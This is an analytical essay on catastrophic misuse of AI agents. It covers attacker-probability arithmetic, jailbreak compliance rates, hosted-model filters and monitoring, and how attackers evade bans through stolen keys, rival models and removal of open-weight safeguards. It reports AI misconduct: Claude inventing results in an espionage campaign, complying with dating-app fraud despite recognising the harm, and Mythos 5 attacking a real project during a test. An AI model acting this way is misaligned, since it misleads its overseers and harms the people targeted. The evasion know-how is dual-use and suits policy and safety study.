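Writers on this subject most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. On 20 March 1995, its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it had to start the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

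The evidence that the cult's members wanted everyone dead is weaker than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest when they say its motive was to bring about the end of the world. The scholar Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack, some of them in jail. According to FJehn, he concluded that they expected others to cause a nuclear apocalypse, which they would survive, and that they hoped to rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. These followers may not have known what Asahara intended, and they had reasons to make their own aims sound less monstrous. But Asahara's reported ambition to be a new Christ also required survivors for him to lead. In Torres's terms, the cult fits the aim of triggering an apocalyptic war better than the aim of causing extinction.

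FJehn also reports that the researcher Justin Meggitt warns more generally that violent groups often argue among themselves about the apocalypse, and may talk about it more when they need recruits or want a stronger bargaining position. Counting every group that uses apocalyptic rhetoric would therefore overstate how many groups would destroy the world.

Aum Shinrikyo is much better evidence that people will try to kill on a large scale, and it also shows how hard this was to do. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the cult had impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, yet never made a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Rosenau infers that such weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many had claimed.

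Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon but failed with a biological one. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, later led an investigation into the reasons. His team interviewed important members of the cult, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe with familiar substances, but growing bacteria requires a "hands-on feel".

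An AI agent could have given Aum a recipe, explained why a batch failed and suggested what to try next. It couldn't have given them the skill that comes from growing bacteria for years, though good advice might have helped them acquire it faster. In an attack on computers, an agent can do all the work itself. Aum's failure is therefore fairly good evidence that biological weapons will remain difficult to make even with expert advice, but it is weak evidence about attacks that require no physical work.

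### Palm Springs

In May 2025 a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. FJehn connects the attack with efilism, an anti-natalist ideology. Anti-natalists think it is wrong to bring new people into the world, and efilists also condemn life in general for the suffering it involves. The choice of target fits that view, although destroying one clinic could hardly change the number of births worldwide.

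If the attribution is right, the bomber acted violently on one of the motives in Torres's typology, using the conventional means available, which is evidence that people other than a few philosophers take such beliefs seriously. The attack does not show what the bomber would have done with a more powerful weapon. A person who bombs a fertility clinic may want to stop births without wanting to kill everybody already alive, and the confusion over Aum's aims is a reason to be cautious about inferring a plan for humanity from one attack.

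### The 3 percent

Hendrycks and colleagues give a number for only one of these groups, sociopaths and psychopaths, who they say make up around 3 percent of the population. They cite one reference and do not define either term. "Sociopath" is not an official diagnosis. The nearest is antisocial personality disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose largely from a history of conduct such as lying, aggression and breaking the law. Researchers usually measure psychopathy separately, on scales that give more weight to callousness and lack of remorse. A broad definition includes many more people than a strict one, so whether 3 percent is accurate depends on the definition used.

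The argument hardly depends on whether the 3 percent figure is accurate. Three percent of 8 billion people is 240 million, and 1 percent would be 80 million. That threefold difference matters little because the fraction of these people who would try to destroy humanity is uncertain by a factor of thousands or more. If one in a million of the 240 million made a serious attempt each year, there would be 240 attempts a year, and the actual number is nowhere near that. Bengio could fairly reply that most people don't attempt what they have no means of doing, so the absence of attempts shows less about their wishes than it seems to. But the fraction would still be unknown, and the 3 percent figure doesn't help estimate it.

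A trait such as callousness is also different from an intention. Someone who doesn't care about other people can still want to stay alive, get rich and have an audience, so they don't meet Torres's requirement that an omnicidal person not value their own survival. A count of psychopaths would also miss the negative utilitarian, who would press a button that killed everyone out of too much concern for suffering, and the apocalyptic believer, who might press it out of love for God.

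The trait is more relevant to limited harm, because a callous person will more readily rob or deceive others when they benefit from it. It may also matter in people with power. FJehn summarises a 2020 report by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who argue that some of the worst atrocities happened because malevolent individuals such as Hitler and Stalin commanded whole institutions. An agent that could do the work of an institution might give similar power to callous people who have never had any, though most of them would presumably use it for something closer to tyranny or theft than to extinction.

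Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that some people who lose their livelihoods to automation will want to retaliate. FJehn describes research by Daniel Stevens and Susan Banducci that gives this some indirect support. It found a possible link between extremism and feelings of threat in British election data. People who want to retaliate would probably target AI companies or governments before humanity as a whole. But the possibility of such resentment suggests that the share of people with a destructive motive can rise, and that AI could be one reason.

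### Motive, skill and persistence

The most serious objection to this premise is that few people who want to cause a catastrophe also have the skill to do it and the persistence to work at it for months or years. Torres describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had the skill and patience to turn a bulldozer into an armoured tank after a zoning dispute. In 2004 he spent two hours destroying buildings with it, but his grudge was against one town, and he apparently took care not to injure anybody. Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine attackers, had written about killing mankind, but he and his accomplice could not get their propane bombs to explode.

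Suppose that one in 100,000 people wants to do great harm, that one in 1,000 of those has the skill, and that one in ten of those would persist. Among 10 million people, the expected number with all three qualities is only 0.01. If a capable agent supplies the skill, the expected number rises to 10, and if it also supplies the persistence, to 100. These fractions are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the qualities are independent. They may not be, since a psychotic episode might make long planning harder, while a fanatic could spend years acquiring the skill. But if past attacks have been rare mainly because few of the people who wanted to carry them out had the skill, they could become much more common once an agent can supply it.

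Agents may reduce the need for persistence. At present, someone who wants to carry out a complicated attack has to keep wanting to until the work is done, and anger, despair and delusions often pass. With an agent that keeps pursuing its goal, the person only has to want the attack long enough to type the instruction. More people must want to do something terrible at some moment during a year than want to all year.

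Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that a catastrophic attack currently takes several people. If one person in a million wanted to end the world, the chance that five people picked at random would all want to is 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Such a group would therefore need a shared ideology to bring it together, and few ideologies call for the end of humanity. This is a persuasive explanation of why such groups are rare, but it assumes that the extra workers have to be human. Someone who could use AI agents instead would not have to convert anybody, and the agents would not back out or go to the police unless somebody had trained them to. Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that finding enough agents will not be a problem.

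How much agents would help also depends on the hardest step. FJehn describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson in which a would-be bioterrorist has to come up with an idea, develop and test it, evade capture and spread the result worldwide. They found that a few powerful attackers were more dangerous than many weak ones, because the weak ones nearly always failed at some step. They acknowledged that this might change if technology made the steps much easier.

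Suppose that an attack has five steps and that 10,000 weak attackers each have a 10% chance of completing each step. The expected number who finish is 0.1. Ten powerful attackers with an 80% chance at each step would produce about 3.3 successes. If AI raised the weak attackers' chance to 50% per step, about 310 of them would be expected to finish. But if one step remained hard even with AI, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the expected number would drop to about 0.6. For a biological attack, that step might be the laboratory work at which Aum failed, and researchers can measure how much AI helps beginners with such work. The reply that agents supply the skill is therefore strongest for attacks in which software can do every step.

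### Many people and small probabilities

Even a very small chance that any one person would act can become a large chance that somebody will. Let p be the probability that a given person gives an AI a catastrophic order over some period, such as ten years. The probability that this person does not is 1 − p. If N people have access and decide independently, the probability that none of them gives the order is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and the probability that at least one does is

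1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

Torres applies this reasoning to accidents. If 500 people each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of them would press it in a decade. Those 500 people would be 0.000005% of a population of 10 billion. Torres concludes that accidents could be a greater threat than terrorism. This is plausible if careful people make mistakes more often than anyone tries to destroy the world, but the 1% is only an assumption.

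The same formula can be used to test Bengio's remark that reducing the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would lower the risk by almost as much. In the table, that number falls from 10 million to 10,000.

| Chance that one person gives the order | Expected orders before the cut | Chance of at least one, 10 million people | Chance of at least one, 10,000 people | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
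| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% | About 950 times |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% | 1% | About 100 times |
| 1 in a thousand | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | Almost none |

Bengio's remark holds when the expected number of orders is well below one. When it's well above one, the chance that at least one attacker remains doesn't fall much until the cut brings that number close to one. For the same reason, Hendrycks and colleagues are only partly right that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people able to make one. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people could create new pathogens. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic, the total chance would be about 3%. With a thousand times as many people, a pandemic would be almost certain, but only about 34 times as likely.

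Bengio's argument is most alarming if somebody is nearly certain to give a catastrophic order, but in that case restricting access a thousandfold reduces the probability of such an order by less than a thousandfold. The shortfall is modest unless the number of would-be attackers is very large. If the chance of at least one order is 90%, the restriction lowers it by a factor of about 390, to 0.23%. "Almost as much" is a generous description of that reduction, but few safety measures would come close to it.

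His remark was also about catastrophes, and most orders might fail to cause one. In the bottom row of the table, the cut reduces 10,000 orders to about ten. If each order independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past society's defences, the cut would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 0.1%, even though somebody would give the order either way. But if all the attempts would succeed or fail together, the cut would barely reduce that chance.

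Nobody knows p, the chance that a given person would order an AI to do harm, and an average over its possible values depends mostly on the higher ones. Suppose that 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million are equally likely. If 10 million people have access, the average chance of at least one such order is about 55%. Cutting access to 10,000 people lowers it to about 0.5%. That is a reduction by a factor of about 109, close to the factor of about 100 for the higher value alone.

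The formula also assumes that people decide independently and that access is removed at random. Bostrom expects an attack to bring the idea to other people's attention, so one attempt could raise the chance of the next. Restrictions are not random either. Screening that keeps out dangerous people would do better than the table suggests, while screening that mostly stops harmless people would do worse. Suppose ten people out of 10 million want to give the order, and a restriction cuts the number with access a thousandfold. If the cut is random, there is a 1% chance that any of the ten still has access. If each of the ten instead has a one-in-ten chance of getting round the restriction, the chance that at least one does is 65%. The number of people with access is therefore a poor measure of safety on its own.

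### The unilateralist's curse

People with good intentions can produce the same pattern through errors of judgement. When any one of several research groups can release a model alone, the group with the most optimistic view of the benefits and risks releases it. The more groups there are, the more likely one of them is to release a model that should have stayed private. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

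Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a mistake and that each of nine groups has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The formula for malicious people also applies here, with p as the chance of a mistake, so the probability that at least one group releases the model is 1 − 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 61%. If the groups agreed to release it only when a majority judged it safe, the probability would fall to about 0.09%.

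Both figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and run the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes a majority less reliable. Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic group could block releases that would do a lot of good.

People who release a model can enable harm without giving it a harmful goal themselves, either by putting it within reach of somebody who will or by setting it free in the belief that it's harmless. Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs includes several ways this could happen. After the government bans the research, some physicists work out the secret and tell colleagues to impress them. Somebody who opposes the ban might publish the secret to show that the ban doesn't work, or because they think publication will do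 more good than harm. If they later changed their mind, they couldn't make all the readers forget it.

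## Restrictions on models that developers host

Someone who wants to give an AI a harmful goal still needs access to a capable one. Developers keep many of the strongest models on their own servers. An agent built on one of these models has to send every step of its work through the developer's computers, so the developer has many chances to stop it.

### From sign-up to ban

Suppose a man wants an agent to shut down a regional hospital's computers. He has downloaded a wrapper and needs a model, so he applies for an account with a developer. The developer checks his payment details and country, and perhaps his identity. These checks can keep out people whom the developer has already banned or who live in countries it does not serve. They don't show what he plans to do with the model, so he can get an account if he has a bank card, lives in a country the developer serves and has not been banned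 before.

His account determines which models he can use. Developers increasingly reserve the most dangerous abilities for organisations they have vetted, a practice known as tiered release. He doesn't belong to a vetted organisation, so he gets a publicly available model.

His wrapper then sends the goal and a list of tools. Before the text reaches the model, an input filter scores it. The filter is usually a classifier, a separate AI model that the developer has trained to recognise dangerous subjects. If the score is too high, the man gets an error message. Otherwise the text goes to the main model, which may refuse because of its own training. If it proposes a command instead, an output filter scores the command before the wrapper receives it.

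If the command passes, the wrapper runs it and the loop continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps, each of which must pass the same filters. Meanwhile, monitoring software compares the account's requests over hours or days. If it flags the account, an investigator can read the requests, close the account and warn the hospital.

Filters help when somebody gets around the main model's training, because they do not depend on it. But the filters and the main model both judge roughly one exchange at a time. Monitoring usually acts too late to stop the first command, but it can detect patterns that appear only across several exchanges.

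Filters are hard to set because the hospital's own security staff, who test its defences by trying to break into its network, send nearly the same requests as the man. Suppose one in 10,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from everybody else. A developer that knows who is asking can be strict with strangers and lenient with the hospital's staff, which is the main reason for having tiers.

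Determined users have evaded the safeguards on hosted models many times. How much this matters depends on how often they succeed, what they can do before the developer notices, and how easily they can regain access if the developer blocks them.

### How often models go along with harmful tasks

Trained refusals did badly in an early test of AI agents. *AgentHarm* (2024) gave agents explicitly malicious tasks that took several steps, such as fraud and cybercrime, using simulated tools. Many models completed a large share of the tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which reviews this and similar tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks when asked plainly. With a ready-made jailbreak, compliance rose to 73%, and the refusal rate fell from 49% to 14%.

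The jailbroken agents also kept working coherently. If bypassing a model's safety training had left it too incoherent to plan, that training would still have protected people almost as well as a refusal.

In October 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, running each five times. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With the safeguards set for approved network testers, nothing was blocked and the model completed 34 trials, so the ordinary safeguards had stopped work that the model could mostly do.

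This comparison overstates the progress since 2024 if one reads it as a single trend. *AgentHarm* covers 11 kinds of harm, and its GPT-4o figures mostly reflect the model's own training. Anthropic's test covers only one kind, for which the company has built special filters. The reported trials also don't show how well those filters work against somebody who tries hard to get past them. Even for plain requests, 50 blocks in a row leave some doubt, because a filter that missed 6% of attempts would have about a 5% chance of blocking all 50.

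Outside the heavily filtered subjects, a hosted model can still comply with misuse almost every time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play fictitious people on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, it identified the harm in its written reasoning but replied anyway. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

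Someone planning a catastrophe would probably need help with computer attacks or biology, the areas where developers have concentrated their filters. But in one biology case, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filters did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. It concludes that filters can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users.

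### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case of a malicious user building an agent on a hosted model came to light in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group (designated GTG-1002). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it broke into a handful of them.

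The group had built a program around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to several copies of Claude, and tracked the results. Most of the tools were standard, freely available security-testing programs. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, trying stolen passwords, and sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

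People chose the targets. They also approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get into further systems, and the final selection of data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example of a break-in, the agents worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing their findings. In an example of data theft, the agents worked for 2 to 6 hours and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

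Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's training and Anthropic's filters failed to stop the campaign at the start. Anthropic eventually detected it because of the sustained activity. At its peak, the group was sending several requests a second, far faster than people could work. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its filters and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

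The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed and volume of requests, and the company sells Claude partly as a tool for defenders. But the general picture is credible, and it supports several premises of Bengio's argument. People gave a harmful goal to a commercial model inside a wrapper, and the resulting agent pursued it for days. The case is weaker support for the fear of a lone attacker, since a state sponsored the group. The group also did not want anything like a catastrophe.

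The monitoring had to detect how the group organised its agents, because its individual techniques were fairly ordinary. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave the group the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. Yet it used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers with medium scores. The group differed from those attackers in using a wrapper that linked the techniques together.

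### Bans and returns

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Four-fifths of the users had misused Claude Code, so most were already using an agent. Most were preparing for attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and only 54 used a model to move between systems inside a network.

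Better detection may explain part of the increase. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how many others went undetected.

Bans often fail to keep people out. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic says the operator returned within days. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

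Others don't need an account because they use stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model. These keys can leak from a customer's systems. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. In another case, criminals used a victim's key for about three weeks. The misuse appears in the developer's records under the key's owner, who also gets the bill. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and reached $1 million in the worst cases before anyone stopped the abuse.

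### What losing access costs an agent

Attackers got in and stole data, and many came back, so one can read this record as showing that the barriers let some misuse through. But an agent on a hosted model needs the developer's servers for every step, so a developer that detects it late can still stop it before it finishes. An agent that pursued a catastrophic goal for months would therefore need to keep its access that whole time.

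The more requests an agent sends, the more likely the developer is to detect it. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the account, the agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 requests unnoticed, and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. An agent can slow down or send fewer requests, but it then loses some of the speed that made it attractive. According to Help Net Security, Google's investigators say that current attack programs sacrifice stealth for speed, though they expect stealth to improve.

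How much of the time a banned agent can use a hosted model depends on how long each account lasts and how long it takes to replace. If an account lasts ten days and a replacement takes two, the agent has access about 83% of the time. If monitoring closes the account after an hour and a replacement still takes two days, the agent has access about 2% of the time. Faster detection and slower replacement both reduce access, so bans are much more effective when identity checks are strict.

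A ban also doesn't erase the record of the agent's work, which the wrapper keeps, usually on the attacker's own computer. Anthropic describes Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly 50 organisations and saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. With a new account, a wrapper like theirs could resume a campaign partway through. It could also switch to another company's model, although Menon and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model can inherit mistakes from the one it replaces.

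Late detection helps short attacks the most. Anthropic reports one case in which criminals went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the following week would have protected the next victim, but it would have come too late for that company. Bans after the fact are therefore a reasonable defence against a long project that depends on one hosted model, but a poor one against theft or sabotage that takes a few hours. If AI makes agents faster, more projects will be finished before a ban can stop them.

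### Vetted access in 2026

Tiered release is meant to avoid this race by withholding the most dangerous abilities from the start. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

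By October, Anthropic had combined Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals into a program with three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models, including Claude Fable 5.1, block most cyber work, while approved users get fewer blocks and access to Mythos 5.1.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
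| Defense | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software and confirming flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A small group, which Anthropic vets with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |

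In the October test of Opus 5.5, blocks occurred in 46 of the 50 trials with Defense-tier access, and the model completed the other four. No blocks occurred with Red Team-tier access, although Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks still apply there to actions such as deploying ransomware.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

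Some evidence suggests that restricting access works. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026; the attackers in its report used weaker models. One criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models also limited a bird flu researcher to two of its weakest models, which could do little more than clerical work for him.

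The absence of known misuse offers limited reassurance, because few people had access to Mythos, the period was short, and a clever misuser would be the hardest to find. Vetting also checks an organisation more than each of its employees. An approved company can still have its keys stolen, and a key with Red Team access would be worth much more to a thief than an ordinary one. Things can also go wrong when a vetted user isn't malicious. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a July test with safeguards disabled.

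The programme also has to help defenders enough to justify the risk. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and reviewers have rated more than 33,000 of the flaws found through Anthropic's efforts as critical or high-severity. But attackers can still use a flaw until it is repaired. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and launched further help for operators of critical infrastructure and for open-source projects.

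### Identifying agents and their users

A hospital under attack by an AI agent usually can't tell that the attacker is an agent, or whose agent it is. The company that runs the model has the agent's outputs but may not know whose computers they affect. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three ways to connect what the victim knows with what the company knows.

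An agent identifier would let a website or other service recognize that it is dealing with an agent, and which one. Activity logs would record what the agent did, and real-time monitoring would let the company running the agent act before the damage spread. In the hospital's case, staff could report the identifier to that company, which could then find the account, close it and give the records to the police.

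Honest operators would have little reason to remove an agent's identifier, but the man attacking the hospital would want to remove his. Identifiers would hinder him only if services turned away agents without one and could tell such agents from people. An agent may also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has a method for detecting this. They also worry about privacy and about giving more power to the companies that hold the records, so they recommend further study before anyone adopts the measures.

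Privacy already makes monitoring harder. Some business customers insist that a developer keep no copy of their requests, which leaves the developer little to investigate later. The virologists' platform used a service with this arrangement to hide its content. In November 2026, Anthropic began publicly testing a system intended to allow monitoring without giving the company the data. As Abdullahi describes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the customer stores the requests, software checks them for patterns of misuse across many exchanges, and the customer's own security team reviews anything suspicious. Anthropic gets information about the case but can't read the requests.

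This arrangement should work well against a thief with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, because the customer also wants to catch them. It would do much less if the customer were the attacker, because the attackers would be reviewing their own misuse. It therefore relies on Anthropic having vetted the customer properly beforehand.

### Other companies and other countries

A developer can close a user's account on its own service, but the user can still turn to a competitor's. When Claude would refuse a request, the virologists' platform sent it to a rival company's model, and the platform's programmers tested that this worked before each new version. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), as described by Help Net Security, describes an attack program that Google's investigators found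 on an exposed server. The program was connected to several leading hosted models and to models running on local machines. It compared web software before and after a security update to find the flaw that the update repaired, then wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement.

If several companies sell equally capable models, the least cautious company has the most influence on how easily people can misuse such models, just as the least cautious research group does when several groups are deciding whether to release a model. Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they learn, and Anthropic says it shared its findings with other developers in several of these cases.

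But companies rarely sell equally capable models. If the only company willing to help an attacker has a much weaker model, the other companies' restrictions still limit what he can do, as they limited the bird flu researcher. How much one company's restriction limits misuse therefore depends roughly on how far its model is ahead of the best alternative without similar restrictions, including models with public weights.

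Governments can control exports, but this may cut off defenders along with attackers. In June 2026, the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, and Anthropic suspended access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version. On 27 June, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that selected organisations were regaining access to Mythos. According to Kumari, by the end of the month the government had lifted the restrictions, Fable 5 was cleared for wider release, and Mythos 5 was available again to a limited group of approved American organisations.

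An American order binds American companies, but a company elsewhere could keep selling a comparable model. The order also took a tool away from an agency that helps protect European hospitals.

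## Published, copied and stolen models

A developer's filters and bans don't affect someone who has the model's weights and runs it elsewhere. The premise that nobody can close off access therefore depends largely on whether the weights of dangerous models stay with their developers.

In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio contrasted scarce nuclear material with software that anybody can download. He made the comparison again that December in the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), presented to a US Senate forum. "Governments know where uranium is," he wrote, and he argued that they must also know where the most advanced models are.

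### Uranium and weights

The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Enriching that much takes a large and expensive plant. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even with free expert help, a bomb-maker would still have to do the physical work of enrichment. This is one reason only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although physicists have understood the principle for about eighty years.

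A model with a trillion weights, each stored in four bits, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can notice that uranium is missing from a store, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. A model can also run any number of times, while a bomb uses up its uranium. Training is the closest equivalent in AI to uranium enrichment, since it needs a huge plant and a lot of electricity, but someone who gets the weights has the finished product and doesn't need the plant.

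In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A bomb reliably destroys a city, while an agent has to succeed at a long series of steps. Enriched uranium also has few uses, whereas the weights that help a criminal may help millions of other people with their work, so society loses much more by locking them up. Bengio quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who asked, "How do you feel about the open-source development of nuclear weapons?" That is a good question about a model as dangerous as a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular model is that dangerous.

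### Publishing a model on purpose

Most capable models that outsiders can download were published by their developers. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular had it attempt 13 simulated computer attacks, each with several dependent stages. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

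When a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, people with the weights can often undo that training cheaply. According to Bengio's statement, somebody did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated attempts to retrain them, hoping that the safeguards would survive real ones. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat defences of this kind.

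In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered dangerous biology out of the training text, leaving less for an attacker to recover. Their small models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in a request. This is a serious weakness for agents, because a wrapper with a search tool can supply the missing text. Filtering also suits a narrow subject better than hacking, because a hacker needs to know much of what any good programmer knows.

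Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it assumed that the safeguards would fail and tried to measure what would happen if they did. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as they could make them at biology and hacking. These versions still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. They might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

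This is more informative than testing whether the published version refuses. But OpenAI could only try the methods it knew about in 2025. If somebody finds a better way to train the model or builds a better wrapper for it, everyone who has a copy can use the improvement, and OpenAI can't take the model back.

### Leaks and theft

Developers sometimes lose control of weights they meant to share with only a few people. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for them. By early March, somebody had posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. In a similar fictional story by Hendrycks and colleagues, a company shares a bioengineering model with approved researchers, the full model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus.

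In January 2024, someone who worked for a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Mistral had watermarked that copy. A watermark can help a company trace a leak, but it does not let the company take back the leaked copies.

Weights kept on the developer's own systems are safer, though people can still steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal them. It also defines five levels of security by the attackers each should be able to stop.

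| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the states that are best at hacking |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

Nevo and colleagues thought companies could not yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it claimed to be well protected against criminal gangs, terrorists and ordinary insiders. It did not claim such protection against the most sophisticated insiders or against states that specifically targeted the company.

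One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could send a one-terabyte file in a little over two hours at a billion bits per second. At a million bits per second, the transfer would take about three months, which would give the company much longer to notice the theft.

AI agents could also steal weights from inside a company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also read secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, and such secrets often include passwords. A developer that lets agents work on its internal systems has to guard the weights against both the agents and its staff.

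Intelligence services are the thieves most likely to succeed, and they would usually want to keep a stolen model to themselves. A lone attacker would benefit only if the thief sold, published or lost the weights. The US National Security Agency lost some of its hacking tools in this way. Somebody published them in 2017, and within weeks other attackers had used one of them in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals.

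### Training on another model's outputs

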